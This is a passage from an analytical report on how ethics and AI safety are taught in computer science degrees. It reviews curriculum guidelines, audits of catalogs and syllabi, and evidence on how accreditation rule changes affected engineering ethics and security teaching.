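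Kumar's main argument is that one programmer cannot change the culture of a company that employs 200, but if all 200 think about ethical problems, the company is more likely to deal with them than if a single ethics officer looks at the product afterwards. Kumar also thinks the problems start in technical decisions. For example, facial recognition works badly on non-white faces because nobody trained it on them. A separate ethics course may come too late, or be too general, to change how a student picks training data.

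The same reasoning probably applies to safety, because a student who tests a model for failures while building it is practicing what the job would require.

CS2023 follows Kumar's idea by giving most knowledge areas an ethics unit. Only a few of these units, including the one in AI, carry hours. ACM counts the other hours in the ethics area and lets departments decide which courses cover which topics. This arrangement is weak because every instructor can assume a colleague is covering ethics, whereas a standalone course is listed in the catalog and has someone assigned to teach it.

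### The objection from liberal arts colleges

Small colleges have a different complaint. In *Computer Science Curriculum Guidelines*, Holland-Minkley and colleagues (2023) argued that no single model curriculum can fit all liberal arts institutions. They warned that one model, or a handful of examples, could push programs toward a needlessly narrow view of what a computer science degree should be. They repeated the argument in a 2025 article on CS2023.

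In *Liberal Arts*, Braught, Davis and colleagues describe an alternative procedure in which a department starts from its college's mission and its own priorities, and only then turns to the guidelines. A college that cares about civic responsibility might end up with far more than 18 hours of ethics, but the procedure would also allow a college to treat ethics as a low priority.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. ACM's *Curricular Practices Introduction* (2024) acknowledges that no guidelines are complete by themselves and recommends the liberal arts article to small colleges. CS2023 also dropped the sample curricula from real universities that the 2013 edition had included, because they were hard to transfer. The two sides still disagree about the CS Core. CS2023 has a plan for programs of only eight courses, or about 320 class hours. The 270 core hours would fill most of that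 time unless the mathematics department taught some of the material. Such a college would have little time left for its own priorities, and a two-week safety unit would have to compete for that time.

### Whether departments follow the guidelines

Eric Eaton, who led the CS2023 AI committee, writes on the University of Pennsylvania's *AI Education* page that educators around the world use CS2023 to help design their curricula. In *Pedagogical Inquiry Grant Report*, Davis, Bares and colleagues (2025) describe a week-long workshop in summer 2024 at which they compared the guidelines with the requirements of their computer science major at Whitman College, a liberal arts college in Washington State. They used a workbook based on the liberal arts procedure, so they treated CS2023 as a reference and did not adopt it whole.

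Nobody seems to have documented a university that did. Muzny and colleagues looked for one, and they cite a 2026 study that found existing AI courses well aligned with CS2023. That study relied on word counts and on grouping courses with similar names, which cannot show how much time a topic gets. A good match also would not prove that the guidelines had any influence, because the professors who wrote them drew on what departments already taught.

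Not finding a documented case is weak evidence that departments ignore the guidelines, since few would publish an account of a curriculum review. But it means that adding a safety topic to the next edition would not by itself get it taught. The addition might be most useful in a curriculum committee, where a professor could cite it to colleagues who doubt that safety belongs in the degree.

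## What audits of catalogs and syllabi find

Researchers have audited catalogs, which list a university's courses and degree requirements, and syllabi, which describe single courses. The share of degrees or courses that include some ethics ranges from 2% to 84% across audits, mostly because researchers counted different things. About half of US computer science degrees require students to study ethics in some form, and fewer require a whole course on it. AI safety seems to be much rarer. An audit in India that counted it separately found 12 courses among 3,395.

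### Degrees that require an ethics course

In *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (2025), Weichert, Kim and colleagues read the requirements of 250 computer science bachelor's degrees in 33 countries. They started from the top 200 universities in the QS ranking for computer science and kept the 148 whose requirements they could read in English. They added the 102 other US universities that offer the major and are classified R1, the top research category in the Carnegie system.

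They counted only standalone courses that were mainly about the ethical, legal, policy or social effects of computing and had a fixed title and subject. Any department could teach the course. General ethics courses did not qualify, nor did machine learning courses with a lecture on bias.

| Computing ethics course | US public (106) | US private (39) | Outside the US (105) | All (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
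| Required | 45% | 26% | 24% | 33% |
| One way to meet a named requirement | 6% | 15% | 2% | 6% |
| Elective only | 14% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| Not offered | 35% | 36% | 62% | 46% |

An ethics course is required by 33% of the degrees, and 46% of the departments offer none. The share of degrees requiring one is higher in the US, at 58 of 145, or 40%. Many degrees elsewhere last three years and leave students little choice of courses, and Weichert and colleagues suspect that departments with little room in the curriculum treat ethics as expendable. They add that departments that give students fewer choices have a greater duty to require ethics.

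Small colleges are almost absent from that sample. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, addressed this by randomly sampling 100 US programs from all four-year computer science degrees at public and private nonprofit institutions. They counted both standalone ethics courses and ethics taught within other courses, and found that 55% of the programs require ethics in some form. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be from 45% to 65%.

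New AI majors do not clearly require ethics more often than ordinary computer science degrees do. Of the 66 majors whose requirements Muzny and colleagues analyzed, 37.9% require a course on responsible or ethical AI, while 77% require machine learning and 92% require a general AI course. Only 21 of the 66 require all three. Of 87 AI minors, 24.1% require an AI ethics course. Part of the shortfall may reflect how courses are labeled, because a major that requires a general course on computing and society would probably not count as requiring AI ethics.

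An AI ethics course is about as common a requirement as deep learning or natural language processing, each of which is compulsory in slightly more than a third of the majors. Departments have therefore not singled out ethics for neglect. The 37.9% figure is a useful baseline because Muzny and colleagues collected the data before ABET's criteria for AI degrees took effect. A later count of the same kind might detect any effect of the criteria, though a department could comply without adding a course.

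### Courses that include some ethics

Audits of individual courses find much lower percentages. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) found substantive AI ethics content in 75 of 3,395 computing syllabi, or 2.2%, from institutions on the Indian government's list of the top 100 for engineering. Courses without "ethics" in their titles could count, because the researchers also searched the learning outcomes for themes such as fairness, privacy and the effects of AI on society.

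About 60% of the 75 courses spent one session on AI ethics, and another 20% spent two. Around 13% spent a week on it (three to five sessions), and only 7% (five courses) were entirely about it. A two-week safety unit in a machine learning course would take more time than all but those five courses gave to ethics.

More than 90% of the 75 syllabi listed no reading specifically on AI ethics, and none listed an assessment devoted to it. Some instructors may have put an ethics question on an exam without mentioning it in the syllabus.

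*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) examined 955 public syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities and found AI ethics in 83 (8.7%), again mostly for one or two sessions. This share isn't directly comparable with the Indian one, which is about a quarter as large, because the American total contains only AI-related courses. The Indian total includes every computing course with a public syllabus, even in subjects such as operating systems, where AI ethics isn't expected.

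An earlier American study by Saltz and colleagues found some ethics content in 12% of technical machine learning courses. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites that figure while arguing that theory courses, on subjects such as which problems no computer can solve, should teach ethics too. Machine learning is among the subjects with better ethics coverage. Dougherty reviewed seven academic years of modules from Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, in which philosophers and computer scientists design short ethics units for technical courses, and found that they covered every major field of undergraduate computing except theory. If only around a tenth of machine learning courses contain any ethics, students who encounter ethics only through embedded modules may not encounter it often.

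### Why the totals differ

The oldest of these studies is the easiest place to see how much depends on the definition. Quinn (2006), in *On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department*, polled 50 accredited US computer science programs in 2005, about a quarter of all those with ABET accreditation. According to Quinn's list, 28 required a computing ethics course taught in the department, 7 required an ethics course from another department, usually philosophy, and 15 covered ethics inside other courses. (Quinn reports the first two shares as 55% and 15%, apparently because one university's course alternated between departments.)

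Of the same 50 programs, 56% required ethics by the strictest definition. The figure is 70% if any ethics course counts, and 100% if discussion within technical courses counts as well. Weichert and colleagues' figure of 33% rests on something close to the strictest definition and Barkhuff and Zegura's 55% on something close to the loosest, so the two do not conflict. Geography also explains part of the gap. Weichert and colleagues' figure for US universities alone is 40%, and embedded teaching plus sampling error could plausibly account for the remaining 15 points.

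Many programs that offer ethics do not require a specific course that covers it. In *Ethics Education in Undergraduate Computer Science Programs in the United States*, Jung, Johnston and Noonan (2023) surveyed 70 highly ranked programs and found that 59 of them (84%) taught some ethics. They identified 77 courses. Of the 30 ethics courses, 11 were compulsory. Of the 47 that only touched on ethics, 7 were compulsory and 2 were unclear. At most 20 of the 70 programs (29%) therefore required a specific course with any ethics in it, counting the unclear courses as compulsory and assuming that each course belonged to a different program.

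The choice between counting degrees and counting courses makes an even bigger difference. If a department offers 40 courses and one is a compulsory ethics course, an audit of degrees counts it as a success because every graduate has studied ethics, while an audit of courses gives it 2.5%. The Indian figure of 2.2% could therefore mean that nearly every student takes an ethics course or that hardly any do. The second is closer to the truth, because the 75 courses came from only 22 universities and nearly all of them gave ethics five sessions or fewer.

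Some collections of syllabi cannot be used to estimate how common ethics teaching is. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) covers 24 syllabi from 16 US institutions. The researchers looked specifically for courses on fairness or ethics, by searching online and asking people, including attendees at a conference on access and equity. Only 16 of the syllabi came from computer science departments, and 18 were for graduate courses. The sample is useful for studying how people teach fairness, but a typical undergraduate may never take any of these courses.

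### The prestige pattern

Weichert and colleagues were worried to find that the most prestigious US departments appeared to teach less ethics. Of the 26 US universities in the top 100 of the QS ranking, 14 (54%) offer no computing ethics course, compared with 5 of the 17 (29%) ranked between 100 and 200.

That gap could easily be chance. Of the 43 universities together, 19 offer no course, or 44%. If rank made no difference, about 11.5 of the 26 and 7.5 of the 17 would offer none. The actual counts of 14 and 5 are each about 2.5 universities away from that. A chi-square test, a standard check on whether two groups really differ, squares this distance and divides it by each of the four expected counts (the universities with no course and those with one, in both groups):

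2.5² × (1/11.5 + 1/7.5 + 1/14.5 + 1/9.5) ≈ 2.5

By convention, researchers take a difference seriously if the result is above 3.84, which would happen by chance one time in 20. A result of 2.5 or more would happen by chance about one time in nine.

Of the other 102 US universities in the sample, all research-intensive but outside the top 200, 32 (31%) offer no ethics course. This is almost the same as the 29% for universities ranked between 100 and 200, so the share offering no ethics course doesn't rise steadily with prestige. The 26 universities in the top 100 do differ from the other 119, with a chi-square of about 4.8, which is above the significance threshold. This is some evidence for the pattern, but a striking result is easier to get if you decide where to draw the line after seeing the numbers.

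There is stronger evidence that prestigious departments are less likely to *require* a course. Among the 43 US universities in the top 200, those that require an ethics course have an average rank of 120, compared with 80 for those that offer one without requiring it and 65 for those that offer none (a lower number is a better rank). These averages imply that about 10 of the 43 (23%) require a course, compared with about 47% of the other 102. A gap this wide would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Some of the gap may arise because private universities require ethics much less often than public ones and probably make up a larger share of the top of the ranking.

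Jung and colleagues' survey is consistent with the claim that few leading departments require ethics, but not with the claim that the very best offer the fewest ethics courses. Using the *U.S. News* ranking, they found eight ethics courses at programs ranked in the top 10, eight at those ranked 51 to 60, and only two at those ranked 21 to 30. Because of tied ranks, some of these bands contain more programs than others, so the counts are only a rough guide.

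Leading universities may also teach ethics in ways that Weichert and colleagues' definition leaves out. Harvard's embedded modules would not count because they are not separate courses. Stanford's engineering school has a requirement that students can meet with a course on ethics, public policy and technological change. Weichert and colleagues accept that a computer science department might hesitate to add its own requirement to one like that. Students at top-ranked universities may therefore get more ethics teaching than the 54% figure suggests. But if the modules are in electives, or students can meet the school's requirement with another course, many will still miss that teaching.

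### Accredited and unaccredited programs

Barkhuff and Zegura conclude that ABET accreditation and research classification are major drivers of ethics requirements. Their study is the best available evidence on accreditation because its random sample includes accredited and unaccredited programs of all kinds. But they looked at each program at only one point in time, so while the study can show that accredited programs require ethics more often, it can't show that accreditation is the reason.

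The earlier counts are less informative. Quinn polled only accredited programs, so there was no comparison group. Jung and colleagues found 14 ethics courses in accredited programs and 16 in unaccredited ones, but do not say how many of the 70 programs were accredited. If 32 or fewer were, accredited programs had more ethics courses per program than unaccredited ones, and if 33 or more were, they had fewer.

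Accreditation and ethics teaching could go together in at least three ways without one causing the other. The simplest is that departments that already teach ethics find it easier to apply for accreditation. A department with a compulsory ethics course can give its graded essays to the visiting team, while one without may decide accreditation is not worth the trouble.

A third factor could also lead to both accreditation and an ethics requirement. A computer science department inside an engineering college may seek accreditation because the other departments need it for their graduates' licenses, and it may also share a college-wide engineering ethics requirement. Barkhuff and Zegura's other driver, research classification, suggests that the type of university matters too. To separate these influences, researchers would have to compare accredited and unaccredited programs at similar universities,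 and a sample of 100 may include few such pairs.

The third possibility is that accreditation changes the paperwork more than the teaching. An accredited department has to prove that it covers ethics, so it has a reason to name the subject in course descriptions, where auditors will find it. A professor in an unaccredited department may spend just as long on algorithmic bias without mentioning it in the course description.

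Quinn's interviews suggest that accreditation sometimes causes a department to create a course. ABET's rule at the time required "sufficient coverage of social and ethical implications of computing." Several department chairs told Quinn that they created their own course because they had struggled to show this coverage during a visit. They said that reviewers wanted to see graded student work, which was hard to collect when ethics was spread across many courses, because instructors did not always set an assignment on it. They also said that reviewers wanted students to study moral problems in information technology, which a philosophy department's general course was unlikely to spend much time on.

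This is direct testimony about cause, but Quinn does not say how many chairs gave this account, and ABET has since rewritten the rule. Some departments were presumably already teaching ethics in technical courses, so the new course may have replaced some of that teaching as well as added to it. Comparing the same departments before and after a rule change would be a stronger test than comparing different departments in a single year.

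Weichert and colleagues doubt that the curricula of the many departments without an ethics course fully meet ABET's outcomes, and they suggest that ABET consider an explicit ethics requirement in its computer science criteria. Their doubt seems overstated because ABET does not require a separate course, many of the 250 degrees may have no ABET accreditation, and their definition excludes ethics teaching embedded in other courses, which would satisfy a reviewer. The suggestion is still reasonable because the rules allow a program to teach very little ethics. An audit like theirs cannot distinguish a department that teaches ethics well inside other courses from one that leaves it out.

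### AI safety in the audits

Mittal and colleagues gave AI safety its own category, and found safety and robustness in 12 (16%) of the 75 courses with AI ethics content. Those 12 are about one in 280 of the 3,395 syllabi they collected. The topics included reliability, safe reinforcement learning and robustness against attackers. Another 11% of the 75 courses covered concerns about generative AI, among them value misalignment and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text hijack a chatbot. Across both groups, at most 20 courses touched on something close to safety.

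Mittal and colleagues probably undercounted safety content. They identified courses through ethical themes, and although these included "safety and security implications", they could easily have missed a reinforcement learning course whose instructor spends a lecture on reward misspecification and presents it as a purely technical problem. Safety content is easier to overlook than ethics content because it often looks like ordinary engineering.

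The US audits are even less help in measuring how much safety is taught. Muzny and colleagues sorted required AI courses into categories such as robotics, deep learning and responsible or ethical AI, but had none for safety, so a course on testing AI systems would end up under ethics or "miscellaneous." Weichert and colleagues would have counted such a course only if it was mainly about the ethical, legal, policy or social effects of computing. Jung and colleagues took their list of topics from textbooks and papers published since 2000. AI appeared in 37 of their topic counts and deep learning in 4, while software quality, the closest topic to safety, appeared in one.

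Courses devoted to AI ethics also rarely cover future AI. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, searched Google for AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025 and analyzed the 24 that met the criteria, 22 of them from R1 universities. Of the 285 coded items, 127 were about present-day applications and their problems, 93 were about practical guidance, and 56 were about ethical theory. Only 9, or about 3%, were about future AI, such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability in every area.

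The 3% figure leaves out some safety teaching, since a class on why chatbots make things up would go under present-day problems and a checklist for testing one would go under practical guidance. It does suggest that students in these courses hear little about the risks of much more capable systems. The choice of syllabi could have affected the result, since 14 of the 24 came from outside science and engineering. So could the coding, which one researcher did alone before a second scholar checked it. Environmental effects were equally rare, at 9 items.

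Tan and colleagues' graduate course on AI failures would be unusual in any of these collections. Individual safety courses exist, and some universities have built programs around them. But nobody can estimate from the existing audits what share of machine learning graduates are safety-literate, because the researchers recorded topics and course titles rather than whether students had to plan a test.

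### What catalogs cannot reveal

A tally of programs that require ethics counts a one-credit course the same as a three-credit course. In Quinn's list, eight of the 28 departmental ethics courses carried one credit, and most of the others carried three. One credit is usually about an hour of class a week for a term, so students at some of these universities might have spent a third as long on the subject as students at others.

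Researchers can also miss university-wide requirements because they usually start from the computer science department's pages. The National Ethics Project, which maps ethics requirements at US colleges, counts a college if every undergraduate must take a course whose title begins with a word such as "ethical" or "moral," or if its catalog makes ethical capacity a required goal of general education. A computer science student at such a college would study some ethics even if the major included none. Weichert and colleagues left such courses out because they doubt that a general ethics course prepares students for the problems that AI raises.

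Audits of syllabi depend on who puts them online. Fewer than half of the 100 Indian institutions posted curricula or detailed syllabi publicly on their websites. Mittal and colleagues filled some gaps from professors' own pages, and warn that they probably oversampled instructors who are comfortable sharing their materials. This could bias the figure for ethics in either direction, because instructors who have worked hard on an ethics unit may be keener to publish it, while departments that publish nothing may still teach the subject.

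Academic freedom makes catalogs a less complete record of teaching, because material that needs nobody's approval may never appear in them, while compulsory courses do. Audits therefore probably underestimate what professors teach on their own initiative, and better reflect what departments have agreed to require. A syllabus can also list material that is never taught, such as a fairness lecture scheduled for the last week of a course that runs late.

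Even an accurate syllabus shows little about what students can do afterwards. Accreditation files probably hold the best records of that, and researchers could use them to compare students' written work at programs with and without a standalone course. But the files are not public, so each university would have to agree to share its own.

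## What happened when accreditation rules changed

Barkhuff and Zegura could not tell whether accreditation leads departments to teach ethics, because they looked at each program only once. A rule change is a better test, since researchers can compare what the same departments taught before and after it.

Other things change in those years too. Employers may start to want the same skills, a scandal may put the subject in the news, and older professors retire. It is easier to tell whether the rule caused a change if some departments met it later or never had to, and if it didn't cover some subjects. If those departments and subjects change just as much, the rule is probably not the cause.

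ABET has made two changes similar to a possible future requirement to teach AI safety. Around 2000, it began judging engineering degrees by what graduates could do, including in ethics, and from 2019 it required every computing program to cover security.

### Engineering ethics after 2000

For most of the late twentieth century, ABET dictated the curriculum, faculty and facilities of an accredited engineering program. By the 1990s employers complained that graduates lacked the skills they needed, and professors complained that the rules kept them from trying new ways of teaching. In 1996 ABET's board adopted Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), which listed 11 outcomes that every program had to assess. One was an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility, another concerned the social context of engineering, and a third concerned contemporary issues.

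According to an essay from the Online Ethics Center (2006), ABET had already required engineering programs to address ethical issues since the early 1980s, but many did not do so in any substantive way. *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education* (Martin, Conlon and Bowe, 2021) cites a survey of catalogs in which fewer than 27% of US colleges had a compulsory course addressing ethics in 1998. The rule change is therefore a test of whether assessing ethics as an outcome works better than loosely requiring programs to cover it.

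ABET commissioned an evaluation from Pennsylvania State University in 2002. For *Engineering Change*, Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein (2006) surveyed people connected with 203 engineering programs at 40 institutions. The respondents were 147 program chairs, 1,243 professors, 5,494 graduates from 1994, 4,330 graduates from 2004, and 1,622 employers. The graduates rated their abilities at the time of graduation from 1 (no ability) to 5 (high ability). The averages below are adjusted for differences in the students' backgrounds and the institutions they attended.

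| Self-rated ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Applying engineering skills | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.47 |
| Group skills | 3.83 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.46 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | 0.07 |

A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. A gap of 0.46 standard deviations means that the typical 2004 graduate claimed a better understanding of ethics than about 68% of 1994 graduates did. For societal and global issues, the figure is about 79%.

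ABET had always required mathematics, so the mathematics row helps test whether the younger graduates were simply more confident about everything. If they were, they would have rated their mathematics higher too, and they barely did. But ratings of engineering skills, which include the use of modern tools, rose as much as the ethics ratings. Engineering software improved enormously over the decade regardless of what ABET required, so ratings could have risen for reasons other than accreditation.

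A bigger problem is that the 1994 graduates were looking back ten years. A decade of work may have shown them how little they had understood about engineering's effects on society, which would lower their ratings for 1994 even if teaching had not changed. The class of 2004 had also been in college when Enron collapsed and the space shuttle Columbia broke up, and both events could have made ethics seem more pressing. Lattuca and colleagues had planned to compare scores on the engineering licensing exam, which don't depend on memory, but they could not get permission to use the scores.

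The employers gave the study's only judgments from outside the universities, and their answers do not fit well with those of the graduates. Barely half of the employers rated new engineers' grasp of the organizational, cultural and environmental context of their work as adequate, and on balance they thought it had declined over the previous seven to ten years. Yet the graduates reported their largest gain in a very similar area. The two questions were not identical, and employers may have raised their expectations. The survey did not ask employers about changes in ethics.

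### How much the rule can take credit for

Program chairs and professors disagreed about why teaching had changed. Among the chairs, 70% said that ABET had a moderate or strong influence on changes in their program's curriculum. Only 28% of professors said the same about their own courses, while 82% credited themselves. Both groups may be right, because a chair who has to document 11 outcomes might redesign the degree and ask for volunteers, and a professor who then adds a case study on a bridge collapse might see it as a personal choice. When Lattuca and colleagues controlled for other influences, they did find a link in professors' answers between ABET and every kind of change in their courses.

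ABET phased in the new criteria by letting programs due for review from 1998 to 2000 choose the old criteria and put off the new ones for six years. In *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes*, Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues (2007) compared the 48 programs that did so with the 155 that did not, expecting the 48 to have changed less.

Chairs and professors in all the groups reported similar changes on 14 of 15 measures, including the emphasis on professionalism and societal issues. The 2004 graduates of programs that had waited even rated their understanding of ethics slightly higher than graduates of programs that had their first EC2000 review on schedule, from 2001.

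Volkwein and colleagues concluded that the rule was a catalyst. Every program had known since 1996 that a review under the new criteria was coming, and those that had put it off were catching up. The timing fits this explanation. The surveys went out in 2003 and 2004, when departments would have been preparing for the postponed reviews, which were due from 2004 to 2006.

The same result would appear if the rule had no effect and some wider influence changed every program at once. Employers were pressing all of them for similar skills, and the National Science Foundation was funding groups of universities to reform engineering teaching. Catching up is also a less convincing explanation for ethics than for other subjects. Programs that postponed their reviews were well behind in 1994 in areas such as design and problem-solving, but their graduates' ratings for ethics and societal issues did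 not differ significantly from those of other graduates.

Volkwein and colleagues describe EC2000 as one important driver of the changes among several, which seems right. ABET probably deserves some of the credit, since chairs named it and the new emphasis matched its list, but nobody can say how much of the 0.46 came from the rule. *Engineering Change*, which ABET paid for and published, is written more confidently than its design justifies.

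The professors' answers also suggest that the rule affected plans for the degree more than individual courses. On a scale where 3 means no change, chairs rated the change in their program's emphasis on professionalism and societal issues at about 3.9, and professors rated the change in a course they regularly taught at about 3.5.

### Ethics content and the licensing exam

Barry obtained the kind of exam scores that the Pennsylvania State team could not. *Methods of Incorporating Understanding of Professional and Ethical Responsibility in the Engineering Curriculum*, Barry's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared 23 engineering programs at nine public universities in the southeastern United States. It used nearly 10,000 students' scores on the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, a national test for people seeking an engineering license, with a section on ethics and professionalism.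 The scores date from October 1996 to April 2005, a period that spans the introduction of EC2000.

Barry interviewed people who ran the programs and read 49 of the self-studies they had written for ABET. These showed how much ethics and professionalism each program required and when that amount changed. Barry then checked whether students who had to take more of this material scored higher.

Scores were related to the amount of required content, but programs that required more did not consistently do better than programs that required less. Barry suggested that teaching quality mattered more than the number of courses or credits, and urged programs to put excellent instructors in charge of ethics before adding requirements to a crowded degree. This is a reasonable guess, but Barry did not measure teaching quality.

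Barry and Whitener (2011), in *How do Civil, Electrical, and Mechanical Engineering Students Compare*, later analyzed the same ethics scores by students' university, their major, the number of relevant courses their program required, and whether they took the exam before or after the program changed its curriculum. Together these factors explained 7.9% of the variation in scores. By their figures, the number of required courses alone explained only about 0.03%. The date of the exam explained about 4.5%, which could reflect changes in the curriculum, the exam or anything else over those years.

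These numbers do not show that teaching ethics is useless. Average scores were around 3.7 points, so the section apparently had few questions, and luck would explain much of the difference between students. Over half of the students were civil engineers, who may not be typical. Martin and colleagues also cite concerns that the exam concentrates on the conduct of individual engineers, so students could learn a lot about the social effects of technology without scoring higher. The study does undermine the assumption that a department can improve results by adding credit hours. This is mildly encouraging for the professor with a two-week safety unit, since a short unit taught well might do as much as a longer one taught badly.

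Unclear feedback from accreditors helps explain why departments add ethics courses. According to Martin and colleagues, Barry and Ohland found that ABET's comments on ethics after a visit were usually missing or unhelpful, and that most programs were unsure how much to teach. A department that doesn't know what will satisfy the next reviewer has a reason to require a whole course to be safe. Some of the computer science chairs Quinn interviewed had done this.

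### The security requirement

Security is a closer parallel to AI safety than engineering ethics is. It is a technical subject that many computing professors never studied formally, and ABET added it to degrees that were already full. In 2017 ABET accepted a change to its general criteria that required every accredited computing program to cover the "principles and practices of security and privacy in computing" from 2019. Programs must include security as a topic, whereas EC2000 required them to assess ethics as an outcome.

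Before the rules changed, few leading computer science departments required a security course. In *The Shocking Data Security Gap in Computer Science Education*, Bertram (2016) reported that the security company CloudPassage had found such a requirement at three of the top 50 US computer science programs and none of the top 10. *Rethinking the Role of Security in Undergraduate Education* had already proposed simple changes to the accreditation requirements for computer science, modeled on the way environmental engineering had entered other engineering degrees.

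As with ethics, ABET let departments choose how to cover security. *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science Programs* (Schilling, 2025) examines what they did, using the catalogs of 81 programs chosen at random from the 359 accredited in computer science in 2023.

- 43% required students to take a course focused on security. This includes the few programs that let students choose among several such courses.
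- 19% covered security within other required courses.
- 38% had nothing in the catalog to show how they covered it.

Schilling called the last figure "shocking," but it does not mean that 38% of the programs were breaking the rule. ABET's reviewers also see self-studies and student work, and catalogs leave out some of what professors teach. For these reasons, Schilling hopes the count is too pessimistic. Reviews come every six years, so most programs had probably been reviewed under the new rule by the time of the study. Either those departments satisfied the visiting teams with material that outsiders cannot see, or the teams did not check carefully.

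Schilling's 43% can't be read as a rise from CloudPassage's three in 50, because the two samples are too different to compare. CloudPassage looked at highly ranked departments, many of which may have no ABET accreditation, while Schilling looked only at accredited programs of every kind. Nobody seems to have counted how many accredited programs required a security course just before 2019, so the 43% could be mostly the result of the rule or mostly courses that already existed.

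In January 2024 Jack Cable, an adviser at the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that 23 of the top 24 universities in computer science still required no cybersecurity course, the same number as in 2019, according to Vumetric's *Wait, security courses aren't a requirement to graduate with a computer science degree?* (2024). Cyberattacks had been in the news throughout, so public alarm was evidently not enough to make these departments require a course. The accreditation rule was not enough either, because unaccredited departments could ignore it and accredited ones could comply by spreading the subject across other courses. Prestige may also help departments avoid requiring a course. Martin and colleagues cite Klassen's finding that high-status institutions can resist what they consider an accreditor's misreading of the criteria in ways that others cannot.

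The wording of the rule may also have made a difference. ABET had introduced a security requirement for software engineering degrees a few years earlier, and Schilling (2023), in *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Software Engineering Programs*, reviewed all 37 of those programs in the United States. Security was less likely than other required topics to have its own course, but the catalogs documented it better than computer science catalogs did. Schilling points out that the software engineering criteria define the topic more fully. The computer science criteria require "substantial coverage" of algorithms and several other subjects, but for security they require only that it be among the topics. The comparison is suggestive at best, since software engineers may take more interest in security regardless of the rules.

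At the same time, CSAB announced that ABET had approved its first criteria for cybersecurity degrees, and programs could apply for accreditation under them in 2019. A university that started such a degree had instructors and courses its computer science department could borrow. Schilling found that programs at universities with a national designation for cybersecurity education documented the subject slightly more formally than others, so local expertise seems to matter a little.

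If ABET added AI safety to the general criteria with similarly brief wording, and departments responded as they did to the security rule, a little over two-fifths of accredited computer science programs would have a course on it, about a fifth would mention it in other courses, and the rest would show no sign of covering it. That estimate is probably optimistic, because security already had textbooks, specialists and established electives in 2019, and a department with nobody to teach AI safety would be more likely to settle for a lecture or two. A rule that took effect in 2029 would not reach the last programs until the 2034–35 reviews, though many departments would probably start earlier, judging by the engineering programs that put off EC2000.

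### Other countries and other professions

Engineering accreditors in other countries introduced ethics requirements at around the same time, partly because members of the Washington Accord, who agree to recognize each other's engineering degrees, have to align with similar graduate attributes. Martin and colleagues reviewed the research on what followed. In Australia, a survey before the change found hardly any interest in ethics beyond a few mentions of sustainability and professionalism. Accreditors there then required exposure to professional practice, including management and ethics, in at least 10% of courses. A British survey described ethics teaching before the change as "rather patchy." Irish instructors recalled having had "virtually nothing" and saw an increase afterwards.

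Portugal is the most useful case because its accreditor took no firm position on ethics. Ethics was mostly absent from engineering degrees there. Martin and colleagues cite research by Monteiro, who attributes this to instructors, who had a strong influence on the curriculum and built courses that reflected their own technical education. Other differences between the countries could have contributed, but the result is what one would expect if professors who are free to choose mostly teach what they were taught. It suggests that a machine learning department left entirely to itself will be slow to add safety until it hires people who have studied it.

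Evidence from other professions is limited. Volkwein and colleagues found studies in which accounting programs responded to new standards by working out what skills their graduates needed, and noted that medical programs had begun to align their teaching with six new competencies. They knew of no earlier systematic study, in any field, that traced the effects of accreditation on both programs and student learning.

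Volkwein and colleagues compared how much of each field accreditation covers. When they wrote, ABET accredited 96% of US engineering programs. The main accreditor of teacher training covered about 70% of schools of education, and just over 70% of newly licensed nurses came from programs approved by the main nursing accreditor. The main business accreditor covered less than a third of business schools. Volkwein and colleagues thought widespread change might depend on how important accreditation seems to a field, since some institutions may decide accreditation isn't worth overhauling a degree for.

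Schilling notes that accreditation is less common in computing than in engineering, so a rule about AI safety would change fewer degrees than EC2000 did, even if accredited departments took it just as seriously. The departments most likely to ignore it would include some of the most prestigious, whose graduates may be especially likely to build advanced AI systems.

### Compliance and learning

Ethics almost always becomes more visible after accreditation requires it, but it can remain a very small part of the degree. Irish programs have to score how much each part of the curriculum contributes to every accreditation outcome, and ethics received the lowest weight. Martin and colleagues also report that Irish programs often cited the same one or few courses as their entire evidence for ethics, and that accreditors approved programs even where the evidence had gaps. An evaluator for the Irish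 accreditor said that academics build technical subjects into a program logically and coherently but don't do the same with ethics. In the United States, ethics courses were still rarely a core requirement after EC2000, according to *In Our Own Little World*, a study of how engineering undergraduates see the social side of their field.

Martin and colleagues call this surface-level change and link it to a culture of compliance, in which a department does only what the accreditor will check. Paperwork still has some value, because a professor can more easily expand a token ethics session that already has a place in the syllabus and a line in the self-study.

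*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 226 students at four US universities in their first, fifth and eighth semesters, from 2015 to 2019. The students improved modestly on eight ethics questions, five of which resembled those on the licensing exam. The paper also describes a study at 18 institutions in which 450 students answered the same survey twice, two years apart. Their moral reasoning became more advanced, but they did not learn much more about engineering ethics, and they became more likely to cheat.

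ABET had required engineering programs to assess ethics for years by the time Howland's students enrolled, so the requirement evidently doesn't guarantee large gains. But neither study included students who weren't covered by accreditation, and the students might have learned even less without the rule.

Lattuca and colleagues asked graduates how well they thought they understood ethics, and the licensing exam included a few ethics questions. Neither measure shows whether an engineer can find out how a system fails, which a safety requirement would need to teach. None of these researchers tested whether engineers were more likely to notice a flaw in a design after a rule changed than before.

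## Classroom studies of embedded ethics modules

Studies of a single course can measure what students learn more directly than studies of a change in accreditation rules, because researchers can question the same students before and after a few hours of teaching. Many of these studies look at embedded ethics modules, and they usually find that students become more interested in ethics and more confident about it. There is much less evidence that students reason better or act differently at work.

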